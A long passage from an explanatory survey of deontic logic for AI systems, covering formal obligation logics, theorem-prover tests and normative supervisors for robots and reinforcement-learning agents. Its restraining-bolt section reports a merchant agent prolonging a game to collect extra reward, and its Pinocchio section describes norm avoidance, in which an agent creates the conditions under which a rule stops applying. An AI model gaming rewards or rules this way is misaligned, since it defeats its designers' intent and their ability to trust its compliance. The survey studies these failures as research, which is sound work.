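The order of the operators now matters. "O always secret" means today's rules require the data to remain secret forever. "Always O secret" means the rules in force at each moment require secrecy at that moment. If parliament repeals the rule next year, the first can be true today while the second is false. LTL on its own cannot express this difference.

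Priya and Rao applied the logic to data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and from a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote five properties for each system and tested them with Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true.

| | COMPAS | Result | Loans | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | it may assess people with prior offences | satisfied | it must decide every application | satisfied |
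| b | it must assess people on non-sensitive features | failed | it must approve anyone whose credit score or income is high enough | satisfied |
| c | it must not mislabel people as reoffenders because of sensitive features | failed | it must treat similar applicants alike | failed |
| d | it must not label people without prior offences as reoffenders | failed | it must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | failed |
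| e | people it labels as reoffenders may appeal | satisfied | rejected applicants may appeal | satisfied |

They conclude that neither system is ethical, since an ethical system would satisfy all five. They tested recorded decisions, not the inner workings of either system, and they say the results are not claims about the systems in use.

The formulas support much less than the table suggests. Under loan property (a), if somebody applies, then O(approved ∨ ¬approved) holds. The formula inside O is a tautology, and SDL makes every tautology obligatory in every situation, so a lender that never replied to anybody would satisfy the property.

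Loan property (d) has a worse defect. Its formula is ¬P(s → approved), where s is true in the test if the applicant is a woman. By the definition of P, this is equivalent to O¬(s → approved), which is equivalent to O(s ∧ ¬approved). Read literally, the formula requires every applicant to be a woman and to be rejected. A lender can violate it without discriminating against anyone.

In the code for the 2026 version of the loan test, Obl and Perm are functions with no axioms, so nothing connects them to each other or to the lender's conduct. Z3 can therefore treat everything as obligatory, which satisfies property (c) even if the lender approves a man and rejects a woman with identical finances. The reported failure therefore cannot come from the code as printed. Priya and Rao also mention an empirical analysis that found a gender disparity in the loan data. That finding may well be right, but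 it requires only a search for similar applicants with different outcomes.

The temporal operators also have no effect, because the code copies each applicant's data unchanged to every moment. The test of the right to appeal marks every rejected applicant as appealing, but it has no information about whether the lender has an appeals process. An earlier listing for COMPAS omits the deontic operators, so "people labelled as reoffenders may appeal" becomes "people labelled as reoffenders do appeal". This confuses permission with prediction, the same mistake that spoiled the translation of the privacy act.

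Priya and Rao illustrate the failure of COMPAS property (b) with a person who has a risk score of 1 out of 10, below their threshold of 5, but an outcome of 1, which they interpret as a prediction of reoffending. This mismatch isn't evidence that COMPAS used race, gender or age, because the comparison doesn't involve them.

Other researchers have nevertheless taken up the approach. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal to verify ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, cites the COMPAS and loan tests as an evaluation of the approach. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses deontic temporal logic to state rules for studying people's mental health through their financial data, then compiles the obligations into logical constraints for verification. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical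 Decisions*, label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and check them with queries in an ordinary temporal logic. Such labels can make a specification easier to read, but someone has to decide which label each action gets.

O would contribute to the loan test only if the program kept obligations separate from conduct. The program would derive from the rules that two similar applicants ought to get the same answer, find in the data that they got different answers, and report a violation (Op together with ¬p). The solver would need the axioms for O as well as the symbol to do this.

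## Can a computer reason with these logics?

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should take an action only if a computer can prove it permissible. People choose an ethical code for a setting such as an intensive care unit. A logician writes the code in a deontic logic and adds general truths about time and action, along with particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot needs a proof from these formulas for every meaningful action. In 2005, the same three researchers programmed the inference rules of Horty's logic of agency into a proof system called Athena.

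They preferred proof to testing because a robot that has behaved well in every trial can still misbehave later. They also chose a style of proof close to how mathematicians argue, so that a supervisor could read the proof and see why an action counted as permissible.

In SDL, requiring proof that each action is permissible amounts to requiring strong permission for everything, because an action can't be proved permissible if nothing in the code bears on it.

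Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, restated the hospital example in SDL and ran it in an existing theorem prover, Hyper. One robot can end a patient's life support, and another can delay pain medication. The best outcome is that neither does so. They compared four codes:

| Rule on life support | Rule on pain medication | Best outcome guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
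| must end it | none | no |
| must end it | must delay it | no |
| none | must not delay it | no |
| must not end it | must not delay it | yes |

To test a code, they added the claim that some acceptable world lacks the best outcome. For the code in the last row, Hyper found a contradiction, so every acceptable world has the best outcome. This shows only that the outcome ought to come about, although Furbach and colleagues describe it as showing that the code ensures the outcome. SDL has no principle that agents fulfil their obligations, so proving that the patient will be safe requires the further premise that both robots comply.

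The same method shows whether a new rule adds anything to a rulebook. The engineer adds the negation of the new rule to the old rules. If Hyper finds a contradiction, the old rules already implied the new one.

### One logic inside another

In LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller and colleagues present, the designer defines each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which can make statements about all properties and functions as well as all individuals. The good provers that already exist for higher-order logic can then work on the deontic logic too, so nobody has to spend a long time writing a separate prover for each one.

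A formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. The designer then defines each operator by stating when formulas that use it are true. Åqvist's system E, for example, defines conditional obligation by a test of the best worlds. All of E takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs and helps people find them). The axioms of E follow from the definitions, so nobody has to enter them. Benzmüller and colleagues proved that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

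Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which passes a question to several automatic provers, and Nitpick, which looks for a model in which given formulas are true or a conjecture is false. A designer can use them to experiment with the logic itself. For example, when Benzmüller and colleagues assumed that the ranking of worlds is transitive, Isabelle proved rational monotony, the principle that doing something permitted leaves your other obligations in place. They then tested the converse, and Nitpick found a ranking that satisfies rational monotony but is not transitive.

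### Peter's data

Benzmüller and colleagues tested SDL and E on an example from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the example, Peter is European and a firm holds data about him.

1. The firm must process personal data lawfully, for example with the person's consent.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them without delay.
3. If it processes data lawfully, it must keep them.
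4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The first two rules come from the GDPR. The duty to keep data comes from elsewhere, such as an agreement between the firm and its customer. Let l stand for "the firm processes Peter's data lawfully" and e for "the firm erases them". In SDL, the statements contradict each other in the same way as Chisholm's:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
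| 1 | Ol | statement 1 |
| 2 | O(l → ¬e) | statement 3 |
| 3 | O¬e | lines 1 and 2, axiom K |
| 4 | ¬l | statement 4 |
| 5 | ¬l → Oe | statement 2 |
| 6 | Oe | lines 4 and 5, modus ponens |
| 7 | ¬O¬e | line 6 and axiom D |

Line 7 contradicts line 3, and Isabelle proved the contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved both that the firm ought to erase the data and that the firm ought not to. Benzmüller and colleagues then tested an unrelated claim about Mary, the other person in the file, and Isabelle proved that somebody ought to kill her.

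The published proof about Mary doesn't use axiom D, so dropping D would not prevent the deontic explosion. With D, the contradiction can also be used to prove that killing her is permissible, which is the kind of proof that Bringsjord and colleagues' robots need before they act.

Writing the duty to keep data as l → O¬e would remove the contradiction. It would still leave the pragmatic oddity, which in this case is a duty both to process the data lawfully and to erase them.

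In E, the rules become Ol, O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l). (The published version adds "given that the GDPR protects the data" to each, but this condition is true of Peter's data in every world.) Nitpick found a model of the rules together with ¬l, which proves that they are consistent. It also found a model where nobody ought to kill Mary. The provers found no contradiction before they timed out, but that alone would be weak evidence, because a longer search might have found one.

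Benzmüller and colleagues count this as a success for E, which does avoid the explosion. But their published tests of E don't check what the firm ought to do with Peter's data. Because E allows deontic but not factual detachment, it implies that the firm has an unconditional duty to keep them. A compliance program that queried E for the firm's unconditional duties would therefore keep data that the GDPR requires the firm to erase. The program has to query what is obligatory given the breach, ¬l, and the right answer then follows directly from the erasure rule.

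### A proof or a countermodel

When a duty doesn't follow from the rules, an engineer needs to know why. Ciabattoni and colleagues devised a procedure for E that always ends with either a proof or a countermodel. It supposes that the conclusion is false and works out which worlds there would have to be. Two of its steps are:

- If O(B/A) is false, there is a world where A is true and B is false, and A is false in every better world.
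- If O(B/A) is true, then in every world A is false, or B is true, or there is a better world where A is true.

Suppose we ask whether Oe follows from ¬l and O(e/¬l). The search starts with the actual world, w0, where the firm has processed the data unlawfully. If Oe is false, there must be another world, w1, where the firm keeps the data, and no world can be better than w1. Since O(e/¬l) must also be true and the firm keeps the data in w1, it must have processed them lawfully there. The simplest way to make O(e/¬l) true is for the firm to erase the data in w0.

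| World | How the firm processes the data | What it does with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w1 (best) | lawfully | keeps them |
| w0 (actual) | unlawfully | erases them |

No steps remain, so this is a countermodel. The engineer can see from it that the unconditional duty to erase the data fails because the firm commits no breach in the best world.

Each step breaks formulas into their parts, and the procedure skips steps that would add nothing new, so the search must end. The procedure keeps a separate list of formulas, called a sequent, for each world, and works side by side on several sequents, which together form a hypersequent.

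### Obligations as filters

An answer set programming solver generates sets of facts that fit a program and discards any set that violates a constraint, without ranking worlds. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents the obligation Op as a constraint that rules out every set without p. If the agent violates the obligation, the program switches the constraint off.

Chisholm's example takes four lines of code. One constraint requires Jones to go, but it lapses if he doesn't. Another requires him to tell his neighbours if he goes, and a third requires him not to tell them if he stays. The last line is the fact that he doesn't go. Only one set remains, in which Jones stays at home and tells nobody, so the program gives the right answer about whether to tell the neighbours.

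If Jones has not yet decided, the programmer leaves out the last line and lets the solver try both options. Two sets then remain. In one, Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in the other he does neither. Staying at home cancels the duty to go, so the program treats both sets as equally acceptable. If a delivery robot used such a program to choose its actions, nothing in the program would favour making the delivery over not making it.

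Cancelling a duty can also erase the record of its breach, which is why Prakken and Sergot objected to this approach. A programmer can avoid this by naming each breach. In an example about a borrowed car, names such as "fail to return car" stay in the surviving set after the constraint lapses.

The translation of permission has a worse defect, because it turns Pp into a constraint that discards every set in which p is explicitly false. If a firm is licensed to lend money but is recorded as not lending any, the solver discards the set, as though the firm had broken a rule by not using its permission.

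### Obligations as costs

Many robots use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande convert conditional obligations into a number that an ordinary planner can minimise. The conversion happens before planning starts, so the robot needs no deontic prover while it works.

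The method first sorts the rules into levels. Level 0 contains all of them. Each later level keeps only the rules whose conditions nobody can meet without breaking a rule at the level before. In the gentle murder example, level 0 contains the ban on killing and the rule "if you kill, kill gently". Level 1 contains only the rule about killing gently, and level 2 is empty. The badness of an action is the number of the first level whose rules it satisfies:

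| Action | Badness |
| --- | --- |
| anything other than killing Jones | 0 |
| killing Jones gently | 1 |
| killing Jones in any other way | 2 |

The planner adds up the badness of all the actions in a plan, so if the rules covered every possible victim, it would score two gentle killings the same as one violent killing.

For Chisholm's example, the program also has to remember the previous action. Helping immediately after telling has a badness of 0, doing anything else immediately after telling has 2, and every other step has 1. Plans with two steps then have these totals, where "wait" stands for any unrelated action:

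| Plan | Total badness |
| --- | --- |
| tell, then help | 1 |
| wait, then help | 2 |
| wait, then wait | 2 |
| tell, then wait | 3 |

This order is reasonable. It ranks helping unannounced no higher than staying at home, which Chisholm's rules allow. But the totals are misleading if the plans have different lengths. Waiting once totals 1, the same as telling and then helping, and an empty plan totals 0. Only actions have badness, so a planner without a goal or a required number of steps would do nothing.

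Claßen and Delgrande report another unwanted result. Suppose you ought not to eat with your hands, but you ought to eat pizza with your hands. Every way of eating pizza then has a badness of at least 1, so the planner avoids pizza, much as Åqvist's systems imply that nobody should serve you asparagus. Claßen and Delgrande attribute this to the method of sorting rules, which comes from reasoning about what is normal, and suggest trying other methods.

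The conversion is provably correct if no rule depends on facts that can change, so the proof may not cover a rule such as "do not vacuum a ward while patients are asleep".

### How long does an answer take?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows, in the worst case, as the input gets longer. The results for the main logics, without variables such as "every customer", are:

| Logic | Question | Difficulty |
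| --- | --- | --- |
| SDL | Is this formula valid? | PSPACE-complete |
| system E | Is this formula valid? | co-NP-complete |
| input/output logic | Is this sentence in the output? | co-NP-complete |
| defeasible deontic logic | Which conclusions follow from these rules? | linear time |

In E, every formula that is not valid has a small countermodel that a computer can check quickly. But every known method of finding one can take exponential time, as in ordinary propositional logic. PSPACE problems, such as checking validity in SDL, need only a moderate amount of memory but are probably harder than checking validity in E. In SDL, the smallest countermodel can be exponentially large.

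SDL is harder to reason with than E, even though E can express more about breaches, because SDL allows obligations about obligations, such as O(Or → r), and each further layer of O can require new worlds. In E, the same ranking applies from every world, so extra layers add nothing. Rules for machines seldom contain one O inside another. Without such layers, a countermodel in SDL needs little more than the actual world and one acceptable world for each obligation that is absent, so SDL is then no harder than E.

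Governatori and colleagues proved the linear result for the version of defeasible deontic logic with chains and permissions, so doubling the rulebook roughly doubles the time. The logic is this fast because its rules and conclusions concern single sentences such as "pay", without inheritance or reasoning by cases. The figure for input/output logic applies to all four versions, but only while nobody has broken a rule and no rules conflict. Otherwise, the program also has to search for the largest sets of rules that are consistent with the facts.

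Variables make the input much longer because a rule about all personal data becomes a separate rule for each item. The file about Peter and Mary contained two people and two items of data, but a bank holds millions of items. Higher-order logic can handle the general rule directly, but a search for a proof may never end. Isabelle often still finds a proof because it passes simpler problems to faster, specialised solvers.

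A robot that checks its actions at run time must therefore have a default in case the prover is too slow. If the robot needs a proof that an action is permissible, a time-out blocks the action. If it stops only when it has a proof that the action is forbidden, a time-out allows the action. As with actions that no rule mentions, the safer default depends on the machine. Claßen and Delgrande's method reduces this problem by doing most of the deontic reasoning before the robot moves.

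Giving the tools more time does not always help. Benzmüller and colleagues report that a master's student, Meder, used Isabelle to define a stit logic with operators for time. The model finders did not respond on examples like the one about Peter's data, because the logic's axioms are true only in infinite models and Isabelle's model finders build only finite ones. The provers may still find proofs, but an engineer can't use Nitpick to confirm that the rules are consistent or that an unwanted duty doesn't follow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program for cars avoids this problem by examining one finite controller instead of searching for models of the whole logic.

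### Checking an argument for human rights

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller used LogiKEy on a much larger problem, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth argues that an agent who acts for some purpose considers that purpose good. The agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, and so must consider them good too. Gewirth concludes that the agent must claim a right to them, and that every other agent has the same right.

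The formal version of Gewirth's argument combines Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. "I have a right to freedom" becomes "ideally, nobody interferes with my freedom", where "ideally" is Carmo and Jones's operator for ideal obligation. Isabelle checked the whole derivation, and its provers helped to find and fix some minor faults in the argument.

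This establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but philosophers can still dispute the premises. Under one axiom, if it is obligatory that my freedom be possible, then others are obliged not to interfere with it. A critic of Gewirth can reject that axiom while accepting every line of the proof. The critic can also question the logic, since Kjos-Hanssen showed that a single breach can make everything obligatory in Carmo and Jones's system.

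A proof about a robot's rules has the same limits. From the second of the four hospital codes, Hyper could prove that one robot ought to end the patient's life support and the other ought to delay the pain medication. That proof would be as sound as the one for the best code, and the hospital would still have to choose between the codes.

Formalising an argument can reveal assumptions that its readers have missed. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) gives an example from Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The informal text doesn't specify whether "everything" covers all possible individuals or only those that exist in a given world. The programmer has to choose, and the choice affects which results Isabelle can prove. In another case, researchers who encoded the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of objects found that a paradox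 had re-entered the theory unnoticed.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto use LogiKEy to teach students of computer science, mathematics and philosophy. They use Chisholm's paradox to move the class from SDL to conditional obligation. In their experience, immediate feedback from Isabelle helps students see which steps an argument depends on. They base this on three runs of a small elective course and on similar earlier courses, and they present it as a hypothesis that still needs a controlled study.

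## What have tests on vehicles, robots and learning agents shown?

A car or robot that uses a theorem prover has to supply it with facts extracted from cameras and other sensors, and then turn the prover's answer into movement. Researchers have tried this in simulation with overtaking cars, a robot arm and several game-playing agents.

### Overtaking in Queensland

Under rule 140 of Queensland's road rules, drivers must not overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues write this in defeasible deontic logic, where a stronger rule can override a weaker one. In slightly simplified notation:

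- r140: ⇒F overtake
- r140exc: clear view, can overtake safely ⇒P overtake
- r140exc > r140

The exception applies only if the car has evidence of a clear view. Otherwise the ban still applies, which is a sensible default when, for example, the camera is dirty.

These three lines don't specify when a car "can overtake safely", which is the harder question. Bhuiyan and colleagues interpret such vague terms outside the logic. They wrote 694 database queries for the overtaking rules to look up facts such as the car's speed and lane. The program uses the results to calculate whether, for example, a gap counts as a safe distance. The simulator records the scene every twentieth of a second, so an 11-second manoeuvre gives the program more than 200 situations to assess.

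The researchers then compared the program's judgements with those of 32 licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors. The drivers watched videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres, and ten drivers judged each one. Sixteen manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal, and the other 24 were close to a threshold. For instance, if the program calculated a safe distance of 10 metres, a clear case might have a gap of 1 or 20 metres and a borderline case a gap of 9 or 11. The drivers agreed with the program in 84% of judgements on clear cases and 59% on borderline ones.

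The researchers had expected about 50% agreement on the borderline cases, and they took the result as a sign that these cases are ambiguous. But a misplaced threshold would produce the same figure. Drivers who wanted a gap of 15 metres would reject both 9 and 11 metres, so they would agree with the program half the time without finding either case difficult. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often the drivers agreed with each other. Without that, it is also hard to judge whether 84% is good.

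### A robot arm and a forbidden cell

The Queensland program assessed manoeuvres that someone else had chosen. The Legislated Planner, introduced in Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), uses the same kind of logic to choose movements. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) report the experiments with the planner in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*.

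A simulated arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a 3×3 grid of 13.3 cm cells, from one cell to the opposite one. The main rules are:

- The cube must stay out of the centre cell.
- When a sign turns yellow, the cube must go to one of two yellow cells, which serve as checkpoints.
- If the cube gets there without having entered the centre, the sign turns green, and the cube may use the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red, and the arm must stop.
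- If the cube is in the centre while the ban applies, it must leave.

A red sign stops the arm by deliberately creating a conflict between rules. It obliges the cube to be in the centre, where it is also forbidden to be. Neither rule is stronger, so both options count as permitted, as they could for the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3. A further rule forbids the arm to move when the cube is permitted both to be in the centre and not to be there. A green sign also lets the cube enter without requiring it to, so if "permitted" meant only "not forbidden", the arm would stop then too. It didn't in the tests, so the program must use a narrower meaning.

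For each push, the system goes through these steps:

1. The planner generates many candidate plans of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, predicts how each push would change the scene.
3. Small trained components called probes read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the network's internal representation.
4. The deontic reasoner works out what is forbidden, and the planner discards pushes that would put the cube there.
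5. The arm makes the first push of the best remaining plan, and the process starts again.

Waldner and colleagues ran three versions of the planner 400 times each. They counted a run as lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

| Version | Illegal pushes | Runs that reached the goal | Lawful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no law | allowed | 99.8% | about 11% |
| filter | discarded | 66.2% | 64.7% |
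| price | allowed if each gains more than half a cell of progress | 95.8% | about 45% |

Legal reasoning therefore made lawful runs about six times as common. It also reduced the number of successes by a third, partly because, under the rules, a cube that enters the centre illegally turns the sign red and has to stop. In the version with a penalty, breaking the ban counts as just one disadvantage among others.

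The sign's colour also affected how often the filter version pushed the cube into the centre. It did so in 7.4% of the decisions where this was possible but illegal, and in 53.5% of those where the sign was green. Without the law, the figures were 72.7% and 35.6%, so the filter version's higher rate under a green sign was not simply due to the centre being a more useful route then.

### When the robot misjudges where the cube is

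The filter can discard a push only if the system correctly predicts where the cube will end up. The average error was 3.1 cm, nearly a quarter of a cell, and one error in a hundred was at least 19 cm, more than a whole cell. Waldner and colleagues call this mismatch between the reasoner's facts and the world the grounding isomorphism gap. To measure its effect, they ran the filter version with the cube's true positions from the simulator, and the share of lawful runs rose from 64.7% to 93%.

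Perception errors also created duties that should not have existed. The duty to leave the centre arose 129 times in the filter version, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The published audit counts the duty as fulfilled in 113 of the 129 cases. That overstates how well the repair worked, because a cube already outside the centre can fulfil the duty without moving.

One remedy is to treat the cube as larger than it is. With a margin of 4 cm, 88.7% of runs were lawful, and more of them reached the goal. The margin cannot be much wider, because a 9 cm cube that stays inside a neighbouring 13.3 cm cell can be at most 4.3 cm from the centre cell. A margin large enough for the 19 cm errors would forbid every position on the grid, so only better perception can deal with those errors.

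### One law, four readings

"Stay out of the centre cell" sounds precise, but a programmer still has to decide what counts as being in it. The cube might count as inside when its midpoint is inside, or when any part of it is. The rule might apply to the whole path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four combinations, looking only at the ban on the centre:

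| Reading of the ban | No law | Filter | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| any part, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| any part, whole path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The filter version is lawful in almost every run or in about two thirds of them, depending on which physical constraint the legal conclusion is taken to mean. One legal conclusion can correspond to several physical constraints, which has been called the ontological isomorphism gap.

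These figures show how much the verdict on fixed behaviour can shift, but not how well a robot could comply with each reading, because a planner built for a different reading would choose different pushes. The right reading depends on the rule's purpose. A no-parking zone is about where a car comes to rest, whereas a closed level crossing is about its whole path and every part of the car. Waldner and colleagues suggest publishing each rule with the numerical reading its drafters intended, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

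### A permission withdrawn halfway

In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during each run that ordered the cube back to its starting cell. They also reset the sign to white, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there legally.

The arm could not prevent this breach, because it had already happened. In such a case, a filter has no good push to select unless the rules also cover what to do next. Here, the rules included a duty to leave, which gave the planner a new goal, the nearest legal cell. In 114 of the 152 runs, the cube was back in a legal cell one step later. However, the planner marks each push only as legal or illegal, so when every push is illegal, it cannot rank a slight intrusion above a large one.

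### Filtering Pac-Man's moves

The arm plans each push from a prediction. Other researchers have worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, which selects an action for every situation.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add rules to an agent that has already learned to play Pac-Man. The player collects food in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. After eating a power pellet, he can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers forbid a "vegan" Pac-Man from eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" one from eating the blue ghost.

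Before each move, a prover for defeasible deontic logic works out which directions could lead to eating a forbidden ghost. The supervisor removes these from the list, and the policy selects from the rest. Each row of the table covers 100 games with a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
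| none | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| eat no ghosts | 92% | 1211.7 | 0 | 0 |
| eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| eat no blue ghosts, and avoid four risky places | 87% | 1336.2 | 0 | 0.88 |

The vegan rule, which forbids eating ghosts, did little harm to the rest of Pac-Man's game. His average score fell by 292 points, less than the roughly 340 he had been earning from ghosts.

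Sometimes every available move breaks the vegan rule, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two edible ghosts. The supervisor then treats each move in turn as obligatory. For each one, it counts the rules that the prover applies and subtracts those that are defeated. It selects the move with the highest total, and if several moves tie, the policy chooses among them. All rules count equally, so splitting one rule into two doubles its influence.

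The supervisor also missed some violations because it looked only one move ahead. Pac-Man could eat a power pellet and a blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so the ban did not apply. The supervisor's log of violations helped the researchers find the four places in the maze where this could happen, and they added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from them. But the table shows a difference of only one blue ghost eaten in 100 games versus none, which could easily be chance.

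This design lets engineers change the rules without retraining the policy. They can also replace the prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with an answer set solver and evaluates it over 1,000 games. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* instead uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a punishment for each violation the prover finds, and it learns to avoid punishments as an objective separate from its score. It can then learn to stay away from traps several moves ahead. This method is slow because the prover has to run repeatedly as the agent plays.

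### Rewards for obedience, penalties for breaches

Restraining bolts, introduced by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues in 2019, constrain a learning agent without running a prover at every step. They are named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes a requirement in linear temporal logic, adapted to runs that end, and the agent receives an extra reward when its run so far satisfies the formula. A small table tracks whether it does, so training stays fast.

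Using the game about the merchant and the bandits, Neufeld and colleagues found that such rewards backfire when a rule is conditional. Suppose the rule is never to cut wood when at a tree. The merchant satisfies it at every step where there is no tree, so it earns the extra reward at those steps whatever it does. It can earn more by prolonging the game, for instance by staying among the bandits and repeatedly failing to escape.

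On one small map, the merchant earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells. No value of the extra reward per step gets the merchant both to obey the rule and to finish its journey. The reward has to exceed 103 points, or the merchant scores more by cutting the wood than by obeying the rule. It also has to be below 60 points, or the merchant scores more by staying with the bandits than by finishing the journey. These limits assume that each step's rewards count for 90% as much as those of the step before. Changing that percentage might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

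The solution of Neufeld and colleagues is to describe violations instead and attach a penalty to each, much as Anderson defined obligation through a constant for violations. For the bandits, they used two penalties:

- 5 points for entering a dangerous area
- 120 points for failing to hand over the goods when attacked there

When the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, the merchant handed over its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though crossing it would have yielded more resources. A single temporal formula cannot preserve both duties, but separate penalties can. The program must also resume checking for violations after each one. Otherwise the merchant would face the same punishment whether or not it entered the second area, so it would go in.

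An exception becomes a bonus that cancels a penalty. A merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gets 100 points back if it has no wood. This works as long as the two numbers match. If somebody later raised the penalty to 150 without raising the bonus, the merchant would lose 50 points for a permitted act.

The researchers found the penalties by trial and error, and a valuable enough cargo could still outweigh the penalty for a violation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan address this in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) by treating each norm as a separate objective, letting the designer rank the norms, and calculating the weights with an algorithm. Their version has formal guarantees on minimising violations. It also handles changes to the norms, which required retraining in the earlier version.

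### Obligations with probabilities

Even when an algorithm chooses the penalties, the agent still weighs them against the rewards for the task. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the norms separate from the task rewards. Their example is a home care robot whose reward depends on finishing its tasks quickly. The norms are that breakfast follows the shower on most days, and that medication follows breakfast every day except fasting days.

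They write norms in a stit logic with probabilities. A norm might require the agent to ensure a probability of at least 0.5 of reaching its goal without falling into a pit. This can express "on most days", which none of the earlier formulas could. But a probability threshold applies to a policy, not to a single day. If the required probability is 95%, a robot can comply fully and still get the order wrong one day in twenty, so monitoring it for one day cannot show whether the robot has broken the rule.

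Ordinary policy improvement starts with a policy, calculates how much reward each alternative action would bring, switches to better actions, and repeats. Makarova and Abbas also check the norm in every round. They prove that the process reaches a local maximum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, though a very different policy might earn more. For example, the best policy might require two changes at once, each of which would break the norm if made alone.

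If no policy satisfies the norm, the method cannot return one, and the designer has to relax the norm or add another for that case. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms to future work.

An earlier study with the same kind of logic, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), shows how to test a duty that arises after a breach. For example, if a medicine cabinet ought to be full but isn't, the agent ought to order more supplies. The researchers forced an agent to make a move that broke its main duty, then used a model checker to test whether the second duty held in the resulting state. Duties in this logic come from the agent's rewards, and the researchers created one duty by placing a high reward on a checkpoint. The test can therefore show that a reward fails to produce an intended duty before anyone relies on it.

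### Pinocchio and his advisers

In these systems, somebody has decided in advance which rules apply and when. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) instead has advisers argue about this on behalf of people with a stake in a learning agent's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. Pinocchio stands for the agent, which will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket for the advisers, who tell it what is right.

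Each norm has a graph of arguments for and against applying it. For a ban on speeding, one adviser might argue that the ban doesn't apply because there is a patient on board, and another might reply that the patient's condition is not urgent. If the reply defeats the exception, the ban applies again. The agent receives the resulting judgement during training. Writing such graphs by hand is slow, so the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments behind an adviser's decisions.

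The agent selects an action by comparing its options against its objectives in order of priority, so a less important objective matters only when a more important one does not settle the choice. This method always yields an action, even if every option violates a norm. The action chosen depends on how the objectives are ranked, and somebody has to supply that ranking.

Alcaraz also identifies the problem of norm avoidance, in which an agent may learn to bring about the circumstances in which a norm stops applying. Suppose a hospital robot may not use the main lift unless it is carrying an urgent sample. It might learn to pick up a sample just so that it can use the lift, which breaks no rule but is not what its designers intended.

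The Legislated Planner shows why this is hard to prevent. When the cube visits a checkpoint, the sign turns green and the ban on the centre no longer applies. This has the same form as what the robot did with the sample, except that the designers wanted the cube to visit the checkpoint. The rules do not specify which exceptions an agent may bring about on purpose. Alcaraz proposes a definition of norm avoidance and several countermeasures. The tests distinguish cases where the agent made the norm inapplicable from cases where something else did.

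### No good options

The systems differ most when every available action breaks a rule:

| System | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislated Planner | follows a repair duty, if the rules contain one | does not rank illegal pushes by severity |
| Pac-Man supervisor | selects the move with the best count of rules followed and broken | counts all rules equally |
| restraining bolts with penalties | weighs the penalties against future rewards | a large reward can outweigh a serious breach |
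| constrained policy improvement | finds no policy if none satisfies the norm | gives no guidance until someone changes the norm |
| Pinocchio pipeline | compares objectives in order of priority | depends on the ranking |

A hospital that knew how serious each breach was could use penalties or a ranking. If it knew only what should happen after each breach, repair duties would be easier to write. Constrained policy improvement lets the designer discover a norm the robot cannot follow before the robot starts work.

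### From a grid to a road

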